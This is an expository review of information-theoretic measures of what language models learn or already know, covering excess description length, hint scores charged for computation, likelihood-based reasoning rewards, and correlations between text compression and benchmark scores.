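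Compression sometimes improved an adapter. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math questions paired with the reasoning for other questions, which cut its GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%. After heavy compression, the same adapter brought the model to 82.9%. A few strong components of the adapter caused most of the damage, and compression weakened them. Much of the recovery came from making the adapter's overall change to the model smaller. An adapter's full size can therefore be a poor guide to how many bits its useful part requires.

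### Encoding labels while the model learns

Instead of measuring the finished change, one can add up how badly the model predicts its training labels as it learns. The method is called prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", and the statistician Philip Dawid developed it in 1984. Each label is encoded with the model's current probabilities, and only then does the model train on it. The total is

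L_preq = sum over i of −log2 P_(i−1)(y_i | x_i)

where P_(i−1) is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the total with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training program. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities and sends it to Bob. He decodes it, both train their copies on it, and they repeat the process with the next answer. At the end, Bob has all the answers and an exact copy of the trained model, although Alice never sent him any parameters.

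Some of those bits taught the model something that helps with new questions, and the rest only recorded labels that it still can't predict. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new labels would cost with the final model. They call the result excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test

Here n is the number of training labels, and L_test is the final model's average code length for labels it has never seen.

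Suppose two models learn to sort customers' letters into eight departments from five labeled letters. With invented numbers, the code lengths in bits might be:

| Model | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 | L_preq | n × L_test | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both models start at 3 bits per new letter, equivalent to guessing at random among eight departments, and both end at 0.5 bits. Testing them only before and after training would show no difference between them. But model B reached 0.5 bits after one example, while model A was still improving after five. Model B looks like a case of elicitation, and its lower EDL reflects that.

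EDL subtracts the final model's code length on new labels because it is meant to count only what carries over to new examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) studies the version that subtracts the code length on the training labels instead. It proves that this gap is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, given the inputs and the training procedure. That supports the idea that the excess bits went into the model, but in this version they include whatever the model memorized. EDL also depends on the training procedure. With a badly chosen learning rate, model B might have needed all five letters too.

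Prequential coding can also compare training with prompting. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses it to measure both a fine-tune and a set of prompt examples in bits.

### An earlier use in probing

A probe's classifier can learn the task itself from its training labels, and in 2020 researchers were already using description length to address this known weakness. Accuracy alone often failed to distinguish a trained network from a random one until researchers weakened their probes or gave them less data.

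Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's internal states. This measures both how good the probe becomes and how much effort it takes to get there. If two probes reach 95% accuracy, one after 100 labels and the other after 10,000, the first gives a much shorter code. Voita and Titov found the results more stable and more informative than those of standard probes. Gekhman and colleagues scored their probe for correct answers without counting the roughly 2,000 questions used to train it, whereas a description length would have shown how quickly it learned.

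### Random labels and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use simple imagined cases to show what EDL counts, including one in which every label is random. With eight possible labels and 1,000 examples, the labels take about 3,000 bits to encode during training, and 1,000 new ones would take about as many afterwards, so EDL is close to zero however long the training lasts. It can even be negative if the model memorizes the random labels and becomes overconfident about new ones. In the random-string experiments, by contrast, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured memorization by counting the bits saved on the training strings themselves.

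Answer formats are a bigger problem. Suppose every training answer begins with "The answer is", and these words take 12 bits to encode in the first example and almost none after that. They add about 12 bits to EDL, although the model has learned nothing about the questions. That is 2.4 bits per example over five examples and 0.012 over 1,000, so EDL per example falls as the dataset grows. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation, so a model that has only learned the format could look as though it had the ability all along. They recommend scoring only the words that give the answer.

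With teaching, EDL per example may rise for a while. If a task combines 100 separate concepts and examples cover them at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to see every concept at least once. Until then, each new concept makes the others more useful, so the model gains more from an example than it did at the start. If the format is quick to learn, learning it can hide this rise by adding many bits at the beginning.

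Another of their cases is meant to explain how a single example can unlock an ability. A learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, then sees a label that fits only one of them, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Because only one rule in 1,024 predicts that label, its probability is 1/1,024 and its code length is also 10 bits, even if the label is just "yes". Such labels are rare. On average, a yes/no label can't reveal more than one bit about the rule, contrary to what Donoway and colleagues write, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. A weaker version of their argument still holds, because a model choosing among four things it can already do needs only 2 bits to pick the right one.

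### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count* reports the companion experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example brought out a large part of what a model could do.

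The most informative test comes from Donoway and colleagues, who controlled what the model knew beforehand. They first taught a model an underlying skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. A task that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, the lower figure can't be a quirk of the task. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

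The two cases also differed in how large an adapter had to be. In elicitation, adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter. In teaching, the threshold was above 1 bit per parameter. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

Outside such an experiment, a small bit count may also be due to the task being simple. Teaching a model to answer "jazz" to every question about musicians takes very few bits, even if its training data never mentioned any of them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues allow for this by limiting the superficial alignment hypothesis to tasks that are complex without a model, but EDL has no such condition. To show that an ability was latent, an experimenter should therefore also measure how many bits the same task takes with a model that lacks the ability.

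EDL also doesn't measure how a model makes its predictions, so a model that exploits a shortcut in the data can have the same EDL as one that solves the task as intended. A low EDL isn't enough to show hidden ability either, because the model may have already answered well before training and had little left to learn.

### Ten yes/no questions

Rinberg and colleagues counted bits in a conversation between two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family. The smaller model, Haiku, tries to solve a problem and then writes ten yes/no questions about its approach. The larger model, Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Anyone with the same copy of Haiku could regenerate the questions, so Opus has to send only its ten answers, at one bit each. A full solution by Opus would take thousands of bits.

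The test problems came from eight benchmarks, and the main results cover the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not. With the ten bits, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

Haiku had also gained time to think and a second attempt. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues let it answer its own questions, so no information came from outside. In another variant, Opus wrote both the questions and the answers. The table gives the share of problems Haiku then solved.

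| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
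| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Most of the improvement needed no bits from Opus. Opus's answers added an average of only about 2 percentage points across the eight benchmarks to what Haiku achieved alone. Some of Haiku's success was probably luck, because it had failed these problems once and its results vary from run to run. The rest suggests that Haiku could solve these problems with more computation, so its first answers understated its ability.

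Opus made a clearer difference when it also chose the questions, especially on MBPP and Humanity's Last Exam. But those questions can contain hints, and Haiku could not have regenerated them alone, so the ten answers no longer account for all the information Haiku received.

The number of possible answers limits what ten bits can show about Haiku. GPQA questions have four options, so even a model that knew no science could find the right one with two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and ten questions like "Is it above 499?" are enough to find any of them. Opus could also see the reference answer, so its replies could have given Haiku answers that Opus hadn't worked out. Haiku evidently didn't use its questions to narrow down the answers this way, since it solved only 6.9% of the AIME problems.

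Programs are different because ten bits can't spell one out. Suppose Haiku solves a share s of the problems with Opus's help. If coin flips replaced Opus's ten answers, they would match all ten with probability 1/1,024, so Haiku would still solve at least s/1,024 of the problems. For MBPP that is about one attempt in 2,700, whereas random text would almost never contain a working program. Haiku must therefore have supplied nearly all the information in its solutions, and Opus can at most have helped select among programs that Haiku could write.

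Seventeen yes/no questions could give a small model the first five decimal places of √17 even if it can't compute them, although Rinberg and colleagues mention these digits as something no series of such questions could provide. Five digits allow only 100,000 combinations, and each question can halve the possibilities. The model would end up with a correct answer, but all the information in it would have come from the larger model.

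## Hints given to models that reason before answering

When Haiku worked again on problems it had failed, it solved some of them without any hint from Opus, so extra computation can have the same effect as a hint. For a model that reasons before answering, a hint can change both the answer and the computation needed to reach it, but the prompt score doesn't count computation.

### Two problems with the simple score

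In the hint score from *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, the reference solution follows directly after the question. A reasoning model writes something in between, and it writes something different each time. Its overall probability of giving the answer z is an average over every line of reasoning H it might produce:

P(z) = average over H of P(z | H)

Pass objects that rare, lucky lines of reasoning can dominate this average. Suppose one line of reasoning in a million contains an idea that makes the right answer certain, while all the others leave it with a probability of 2^−40. The answer's true code length is then about 20 bits, almost entirely because of the lucky case. An experimenter who samples a few hundred lines of reasoning will almost certainly miss that case and estimate 40 bits.

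The average also doesn't show how much a hint shortens the reasoning. If a model needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning to assign an answer a probability close to one, and only 200 with a hint, the hint scores about zero because the final probability is nearly the same either way. Measuring the probability before the reasoning starts doesn't solve this, because a hint may help only after the model has reasoned from it.

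### Charging for computation

Pass's solution comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who in 1973 combined the length of a program with the logarithm of its running time. For a chosen answer z, the measurement has five steps:

1. The model reasons about the question, and the experimenter records what it writes.
2. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off at every possible point t, including the very beginning, and computes the probability of z there.
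3. At each point, the experimenter adds the code length of z to the logarithm of κ(t), the cost of computing up to that point and writing the answer. The lowest total is L(H) = minimum over t of [ −log2 P(z | first t tokens of H) + log2 κ(t) ].
4. The experimenter repeats this for many lines of reasoning and takes the median of L(H).
5. The value of the hint is the median without the hint minus the median with it.

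The table shows one line of reasoning without a hint and one with it, using invented numbers.

| Cost | P(answer), no hint | Total bits | P(answer), hint | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/256 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 1/1,024 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| 128 | 1/64 | 6 + 7 = 13 | 1/2 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The lowest total is 10 bits without the hint and 8 bits with it. If these are also the medians, the hint is worth 2 bits. The simple score would be −2 bits at the first cut-off and zero at the last.

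Suppose we keep a line of reasoning fixed up to some point and generate answers from there until z appears. This takes 1/P attempts on average, and each attempt uses an amount of computation κ, so the expected computation is κ/P. L(H) is the logarithm of κ/P at the best cut-off. In the example, κ/P is 1,024 without the hint and 128 ÷ (1/2) = 256 with it, a fourfold saving. In general, a hint worth b bits makes the expected computation for the median line of reasoning 2^b times smaller.

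Finding the best cut-off requires knowing the answer, so this measures the compute needed to reproduce a known answer, which can be much less than discovering it takes. This problem disappears when a program can check solutions and its verdict serves as the target. L(H) is then the logarithm of the compute used by the time the reasoning first contains a solution that passes, and the hint's value is the logarithm of the ratio between the two median amounts of compute.

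### Twelve arithmetic problems

Pass tried the measure on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model. He drew 100 problems from the GSM8K training set and kept the first twelve whose reference solutions had at least three steps. The hint was the first step of the solution. In one problem, someone sees 300 birds at a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second and 200 fewer than that on the third, for a total of 1,300. The hint is the calculation that gives 600 birds for the second day.

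Pass put the hint at the start of the model's own reasoning. In a preliminary comparison, the same sentence had much less effect in the user's message, possibly because the model treated it as a claim to check. For each problem, he sampled 64 lines of reasoning with the hint and 64 without. The main formula for computing resources counted 1 unit for each token the model was given and 32 for each token it wrote, because computers can process existing text in parallel but have to generate new text one token at a time.

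He reported the value at the median and at the 20th and 80th percentiles of L(H). In six of the twelve problems, the hint had a positive value at all three. In five of those six, it made the right answer less likely when the model had to answer immediately, and in the sixth it helped only slightly. One plausible reason is that a hint ending in "600 birds" makes the model more likely to answer 600 until it has done the remaining steps. With the hint, the right answer became likely after less reasoning, which outweighed its lower probability at the start.

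In the other six problems, the hint hurt, made almost no difference or had mixed effects. Sometimes it helped the better lines of reasoning and hurt the worse ones, and sometimes it did the reverse. A correct step from a human solution isn't necessarily useful to a particular model.

Pass also recalculated the values as if the reasoning already existed and the model only had to read it, at 1 unit per token. For several problems, the hint's value fell to almost nothing, so the hint probably just saved the model work it could have done itself. For others, a substantial value remained, which suggests that the hint led the model to reasoning it would not otherwise have reached.

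Twelve problems are enough to show that the simple score can have the wrong sign, but not how often it does, especially since Pass formed the group of six by selecting the problems with positive values. The estimates for single problems are also rough. His theorem guarantees that with 64 samples, both sample medians have about a 98% probability of lying between the true 30th and 70th percentiles, which can be far apart.

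The experiment had no control hint, such as a false first step or a step from another problem, so we can't tell how much of the value came from the content of the step and how much from starting the reasoning in the style of a worked solution. The calculation also counts given text at a lower rate than text the model writes. A 40-token step counts as 40 units when Pass supplies it and 1,280 when the model writes it, so part of the saving follows from the rates he chose.

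### The cost of searching with restarts

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, measure the time it takes to find an answer that a program can check. They first note that luck can make a search look fast. Suppose a search has to find one 20-bit string among about a million. A program that guesses the first 10 bits at random has to try only 1,024 endings, but it guesses correctly in only about one of every 1,024 runs. Dividing the length of a successful run by its probability gives about a million, so guessing saves no time overall. Achille and Soatto call the smallest such ratio the proper time.

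Often many lines of reasoning lead to a solution. If F(t) is the probability of finding one within t steps, and the search starts afresh after every t steps, the expected cost is t/F(t). The search cost is the lowest value this can take:

search cost = minimum over t of t / F(t)

Nobody knows the best t in advance, but standard restart schedules come within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

Pass's median and the average number of steps with restarts can give different values for the same hint. Suppose a model solves a problem within 100 steps in 10% of attempts and needs 10,000 steps in the rest. The median is 10,000 steps, but restarting every 100 steps finds a solution in 1,000 steps on average. A hint that raises the share of fast attempts from 10% to 40% leaves the median unchanged, so it is worth 0 bits by that measure, but it cuts the average with restarts to 250 steps, a gain of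 2 bits. A hint that shortens the slow attempts to 5,000 steps is worth 1 bit by the median and 0 bits by the average with restarts.

The search cost matters more to someone who can check answers and start again. Pass prefers the median because the search cost can depend on successes so rare that estimating it would take an exponential number of samples. When answers can be checked, the logarithm of the search cost is the lowest value, over all δ, of Pass's measure at the quantile δ plus log2(1/δ). In the example, the lowest value is at δ = 0.1, which gives a search cost of 100/0.1 = 1,000.

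Achille and Soatto also apply the idea to training. They prove that the largest speedup training data can give on a checkable problem is a factor of 2^n, where n is the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution, or the number of bits by which having the data shortens the solution's shortest description. With unlimited time, no training is necessary, because a program can try every candidate until one passes. Such a program is also short, so a measure like task complexity, which counts a program's length but not its running time, doesn't distinguish brute force from skill. Achille and Soatto call systems that succeed this way "savants" and recommend measuring success per unit of computation. Task accuracy can overstate what a model has learned if the test doesn't limit computation.

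### A person's share of a text

When someone writes with a language model, the prompt is a kind of hint too, and teachers, publishers and copyright offices may want to know how much of the result it accounts for. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a normalized prompt score:

human contribution = prompt score / code length of the text without the prompt

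If an article takes 1,000 bits without the prompt and 400 with it, the score is 0.6. Xie and colleagues had models produce news articles, poems and abstracts from a full human draft, a summary, a title or just a subject, and the score fell in that order. On 1,500 pairs of texts, the score and human annotators agreed 96% of the time on which text contained more human contribution. Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which made agreement easier. The score doesn't count computation, so it can miss the contribution of a prompt that mainly reduces the reasoning a model needs to do.

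Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, showed that meaningless text can easily inflate the score, as Pass's random string would suggest. They added eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to articles written by seven models, then scored each article with and without the identifiers in the prompt. Including them raised the average score by 32 to 51 points on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the model, and raised the scores of all 2,100 articles. As a control, they put different identifiers of the same form in the prompt. Scores were still 16 to 29 points higher with the matching identifiers, so that part of the gain came from copying exact values.

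This happens because the score is an average over the parts of a text, weighted by each part's code length without the prompt. In an example by Amin and colleagues, the body of an article has a code length of 400 units and a score of 0.40, while the identifiers have a code length of 100 units and a score of 0.95. The whole article then scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. For Llama-3.1-8B, eight short strings made up about half the code length of a 200-word article. A hint's prompt score adds up bits in the same way, so an unusual name or number in a reference solution can count for more than the step that solves the problem.

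A score computed from the prompt and the text also can't identify who wrote the prompt. If a person pastes in an outline from an earlier conversation with the model, the score counts the model's ideas as the person's. Tests of knowledge have the same problem, because the bits a hint seems to supply may have originally come from the model.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes text predictable

A model that reasons before answering writes its own hint. Several training methods now reward such reasoning according to how well it helps the model predict a text. An early one, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), lets a model reason about the next token of an ordinary text and rewards it if its prediction is correct.

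Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced this all-or-nothing reward with a difference in log-probability:

reward = log P(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log P_old(next token | text so far)

P_old comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts the token without reasoning. Apart from this older baseline, the reward is a prompt score with the reasoning as the prompt and one token as the target. The program samples several lines of reasoning at the same place in the text and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens and doesn't train the model directly on the next token.

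The table gives average accuracy on math and science benchmarks. "Post-training" is further training on worked reasoning and checkable math problems, and it is the same for all versions of a model.

| Model | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after post-training | With RLP, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

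The Qwen model reached only 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text, or 39.9% after post-training. Writing out reasoning takes a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the methods using equal amounts of it. This let ordinary training use 35 times as much text, but it reached 38.0% on a slightly different average, against 43.4% for RLP. RLP also beat *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, by 42.9% to 35.7%, when both rewarded the same number of tokens.

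Other methods score the reasoning by how probable it makes a whole reference answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the model's answer with the correct one and uses the log-probability of the correct answer, given the reasoning, as a reward. Two pieces of reasoning that both ended in wrong answers can therefore get different rewards, depending on how well each supports the correct answer.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards. The table shows its results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy is measured on answers generated by picking the most likely token at each step, and the last column gives the paper's perplexities converted to bits.

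| Training | Accuracy | Bits per token of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 6.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.7% | 3.8 |
| Reward for log-probability of the correct answer | 43.3% | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, without reasoning | 14.4% | 1.4 |

The two kinds of reward led to about the same accuracy but very different code lengths. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a model trained on log-probability learns not to be confidently wrong and keeps some probability on every plausible answer. The fine-tuned model in the last row saved almost as many bits while solving fewer problems than before training. It probably saved them by learning what answers to such problems look like.

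Spreading probability over plausible answers also lowers accuracy when the program samples answers at random instead of taking the most likely tokens. With sampling, the model rewarded for log-probability got 34.7% right, compared with 41.4% for the one rewarded for correct answers.

With long reference answers, the reasoning nearly disappeared. On mathematical proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and it predicted the proofs exactly as well as a model fine-tuned without reasoning. At the start of training, longer reasoning tended to lower the probability of the reference answer, so training rewarded shorter reasoning. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. With rewards based on the plain probability instead of its logarithm, the model learned almost nothing on the proofs because the probability of an exact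 match was practically zero.

### Whether the reasoning was already there

RLP gives some reason to think that the model could already produce useful reasoning before training. The model writes its reasoning without seeing the next token, so it can't copy the token as it could from a hint. Training can also reinforce only reasoning that the model has produced at least once.

The results for Nemotron support the same conclusion. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam rose from 54% to 79% after RLP on 250 million tokens. It had already been trained on almost 80,000 times as much text, so it had most likely learned the facts before RLP. Some of the rise may only reflect better presentation of answers. Post-training also reduced RLP's overall lead from 18.5 points to 2.8, so ordinary methods could also bring out most of what RLP did.

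The model may not have had all of its later reasoning from the start. Each reward depends on the real text, so training on it gives the model a little information about that text. Over thousands of updates, reasoning that the original model would practically never have written can become common. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that rewarding a model by its own judgment can only sharpen what it already covers, but that limit doesn't apply when the reward uses real text or a reference answer. The log-probability method of Kwiatkowski and colleagues also teaches the model the reference answer directly, by training it to predict that answer.

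The collapse on proofs is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that no reasoning the model could produce helped with long answers, or that the training was too short to find reasoning that did. A similar experiment by Tang and colleagues ran about ten times as long, and training with reasoning eventually did better than fine-tuning without it.

A more direct test would have the original model write 1,000 separate lines of reasoning for each question. If the best one made the answer about as predictable as the trained model's reasoning does, the original model could already produce useful reasoning, though perhaps rarely. But picking the best one requires knowing the answer, and a choice among 1,000 can convey up to 10 bits about it. So only savings well over 10 bits per question would show that the reasoning itself had helped.

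## Compression and benchmark scores across many models

A prompt score compares a model with itself, but researchers have also used code lengths without any prompt to compare different models. They rank the models by how well they compress the same text, then check whether the best compressors also answer the most questions correctly. The models differ in size, training data and design, so a match between the two rankings isn't enough to identify its cause.

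### Counting the model's own size

The idea that compressing text takes intelligence is older than today's language models. In 2006, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a prize for compressing an excerpt from Wikipedia. He later worked on the study by Delétang and colleagues, who also compressed their gigabyte of Wikipedia with models much smaller and much larger than Llama 2. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, first for the text alone and then with 16 bits added for each model parameter.

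| Compressor | Text alone | Text and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The best model ranks last when the compressed size includes the parameters. The small Transformers had an advantage because Delétang and colleagues had trained them on the first tenth of the same file, but the large model's 140 gigabytes of parameters would outweigh any such advantage. A model this large would reduce the total size only when compressing terabytes of text. Comparisons with benchmark scores leave out the parameters, which makes sense if the aim is to find out what a model can do rather than how few bits it would take to transmit it.

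Code lengths also depend on more than stored knowledge. The largest Chinchilla model was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed recorded speech to 21.0% of its original size, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a program designed for audio. The model is very unlikely to have known the recordings, so it must have picked up patterns within each 2,048-byte sample. The same skill shortens the code for ordinary writing.

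### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better are also more accurate on tasks. For each of three kinds of ability, they collected recent text that they hoped the models had not seen in training.

| Ability | Text from 2023 | Characters | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 131 million | 5 |
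| Programming | Code from GitHub, mostly Python | 98 million | 3 |
| Mathematics | Research papers | 101 million | 4 |

Huang and colleagues measured bits per character for 31 base models and compared the results with average benchmark scores. The overall correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean all the models lay exactly on a falling straight line. Scores were typically 3.1 percentage points off the line. The overall correlation covers at most 19 models, because the researchers tested specialized code and math models only in their own fields. Within each field, the correlation was about −0.95.

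The correlation depended on the kind of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared math scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks. When models solved math problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and math papers predicted their scores better than compression of either alone. So compression reflects something about particular subjects as well as general fluency.

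### Newer models and newer text

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had trouble reproducing the straight line with more recent code models. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, they first used the same setup and found no clear correlation. One problem was that base models often wrote nothing a grader could use. StarCoder2-3B, for example, produced 136 empty answers on a single programming benchmark.

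Xuyang and colleagues therefore trained each model briefly on up to 4,995 examples in the format the tests required, after which StarCoder2-3B left only one answer empty. They also added tests of explaining, repairing and reasoning about code in several languages. They measured compression on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. Bits per character now correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. They conclude that the true relationship is a curve and that earlier studies saw a nearly straight part of it. Their straight line had twice the error of the curve, but one error appears to be measured on the score and the other on its logarithm, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shape.

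The format training is more relevant to latent knowledge. Two CodeLlama models scored low at first, and the training moved them closer to the curve. Their code lengths had pointed to an ability that the original test missed. The training examples included programming problems with solutions, so they may have taught more than format, although Xuyang and colleagues tried to use only material the models had already seen. The curve fit single tasks less well than the average, especially code repair.

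*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on 7,000 samples of text from July 2026, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Models that compressed the papers and code better tended to do better on MMLU. The rank correlation between compressed size and MMLU score was −0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.78.

Much of this correlation could be due to model size. The models ranged from about 0.1 to 36 billion parameters, and a curve based on size alone accounted for 91.5% of the variation in compression. Larger models usually do better on exams too, so compression and exam scores would improve together even if compression measured nothing beyond size. Tan and colleagues don't report how much of the correlation with MMLU remains among models of equal size.

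The ranking of models depends on the text they compress. The table compares two models of similar size, giving compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Text | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Qwen3 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 10.18% | 10.21% |
| News | 8.23% | 8.61% |
| English encyclopedia | 8.03% | 8.19% |
| Mathematics papers | 7.47% | 6.15% |
| C++ code | 4.66% | 3.63% |

The older model would rank first on news alone. Tan and colleagues removed the general trend across models and found that models that did unusually well on code also tended to do unusually well on scientific papers (a correlation of 0.84), but results on code and news were practically unrelated (−0.02).

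### Why a rare fact disappears in the average

A correlation across models is weak evidence of how much any one model's score understates its knowledge. If every model in a comparison had the knowledge to score ten points higher than it does, adding ten points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Even a perfect correlation therefore can't show that task accuracy captures all of the models' knowledge. A model well below the line, as CodeLlama was, is a reasonable candidate for latent knowledge, but a gap of two or three points could come from the wording of the test.

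The average is even less useful for judging whether a model knows a single fact. Suppose a collection of 100 million characters mentions the founding year of a small museum three times. A model that knows the year might save 15 bits at each mention, or 45 bits in total, which lowers its average by 0.00000045 bits per character. If the collection also contains a million commas, another model that saves a hundredth of a bit on each comma saves 10,000 bits, more than 200 times as much.

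The differences between real models are larger still. In Tan and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B compressed encyclopedia articles to 7.66% of their original size, and Qwen3 8B compressed them to 8.19%. The difference is about 0.042 bits per byte, or 4.2 million bits over 100 million characters of plain English, which is equivalent to about 94,000 facts like the museum's founding year. Llama might have learned many more such facts, or it might just be better at predicting the style of an encyclopedia, and the average doesn't show which. To find out whether a model knows when the museum was founded, an experimenter has to score the year by itself, the way Allen-Zhu and Li scored only the facts in their invented biographies.

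### Smooth probabilities and sudden jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at chance level and accuracy rises sharply once models reach a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples. It also describes a 2023 argument by Rylan Schaeffer and others that these jumps may result from the grading. Token probabilities improve smoothly over the same range of sizes, but grading that accepts only exact answers misses the early progress.

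The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and each model gives every correct token the same probability.

| Model | Probability of each token | Code length of the answer | Chance of writing it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10.0 bits | 0.1% |
| B | 0.6 | 7.4 bits | 0.6% |
| C | 0.7 | 5.1 bits | 2.8% |
| D | 0.8 | 3.2 bits | 10.7% |
| E | 0.9 | 1.5 bits | 34.9% |

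The code length falls by 1.7 to 2.6 bits at each step. Accuracy hardly changes between A and C, then rises by 24 points between D and E. The change can be more abrupt if the model always writes its most probable token, because an answer goes from wrong to right as soon as its last incorrect token is no longer the most probable.

Not everyone accepts this explanation of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already tried partial-credit grading on three tasks where the model writes text, and the jumps remained. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the smooth measure that the 2023 analysis used for arithmetic, which was the number of tokens one would have to change to correct an answer. By that measure, a product with three of its four digits right is nearly correct, though a model could get those digits right without being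 able to multiply.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to scoring multiple-choice tests by the correct option's perplexity, because this ignores the wrong options. It makes a similar point about the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest). On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option a quarter has 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though neither has learned anything about the questions.

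A smooth fall in code length before a jump in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that the smaller models had the ability in a weaker form. The fall may come from learning the answer format, which a model can do long before it learns the subject matter. Scoring the wrong answers too would show whether it does.

### Why loss can fail to predict accuracy

Accuracy is also hard to forecast because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of the wrong options has 0.6, it answers incorrectly, although the code length of the correct option is 1.3 bits in both cases.

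Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, use this example to explain results from five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score followed the amount of computation used in its training. They did this at several stages of turning a log-probability into a grade:

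1. With the log-probability of the correct option, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a school science test.
2. After they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of the questions passed that mark.
3. Grading each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

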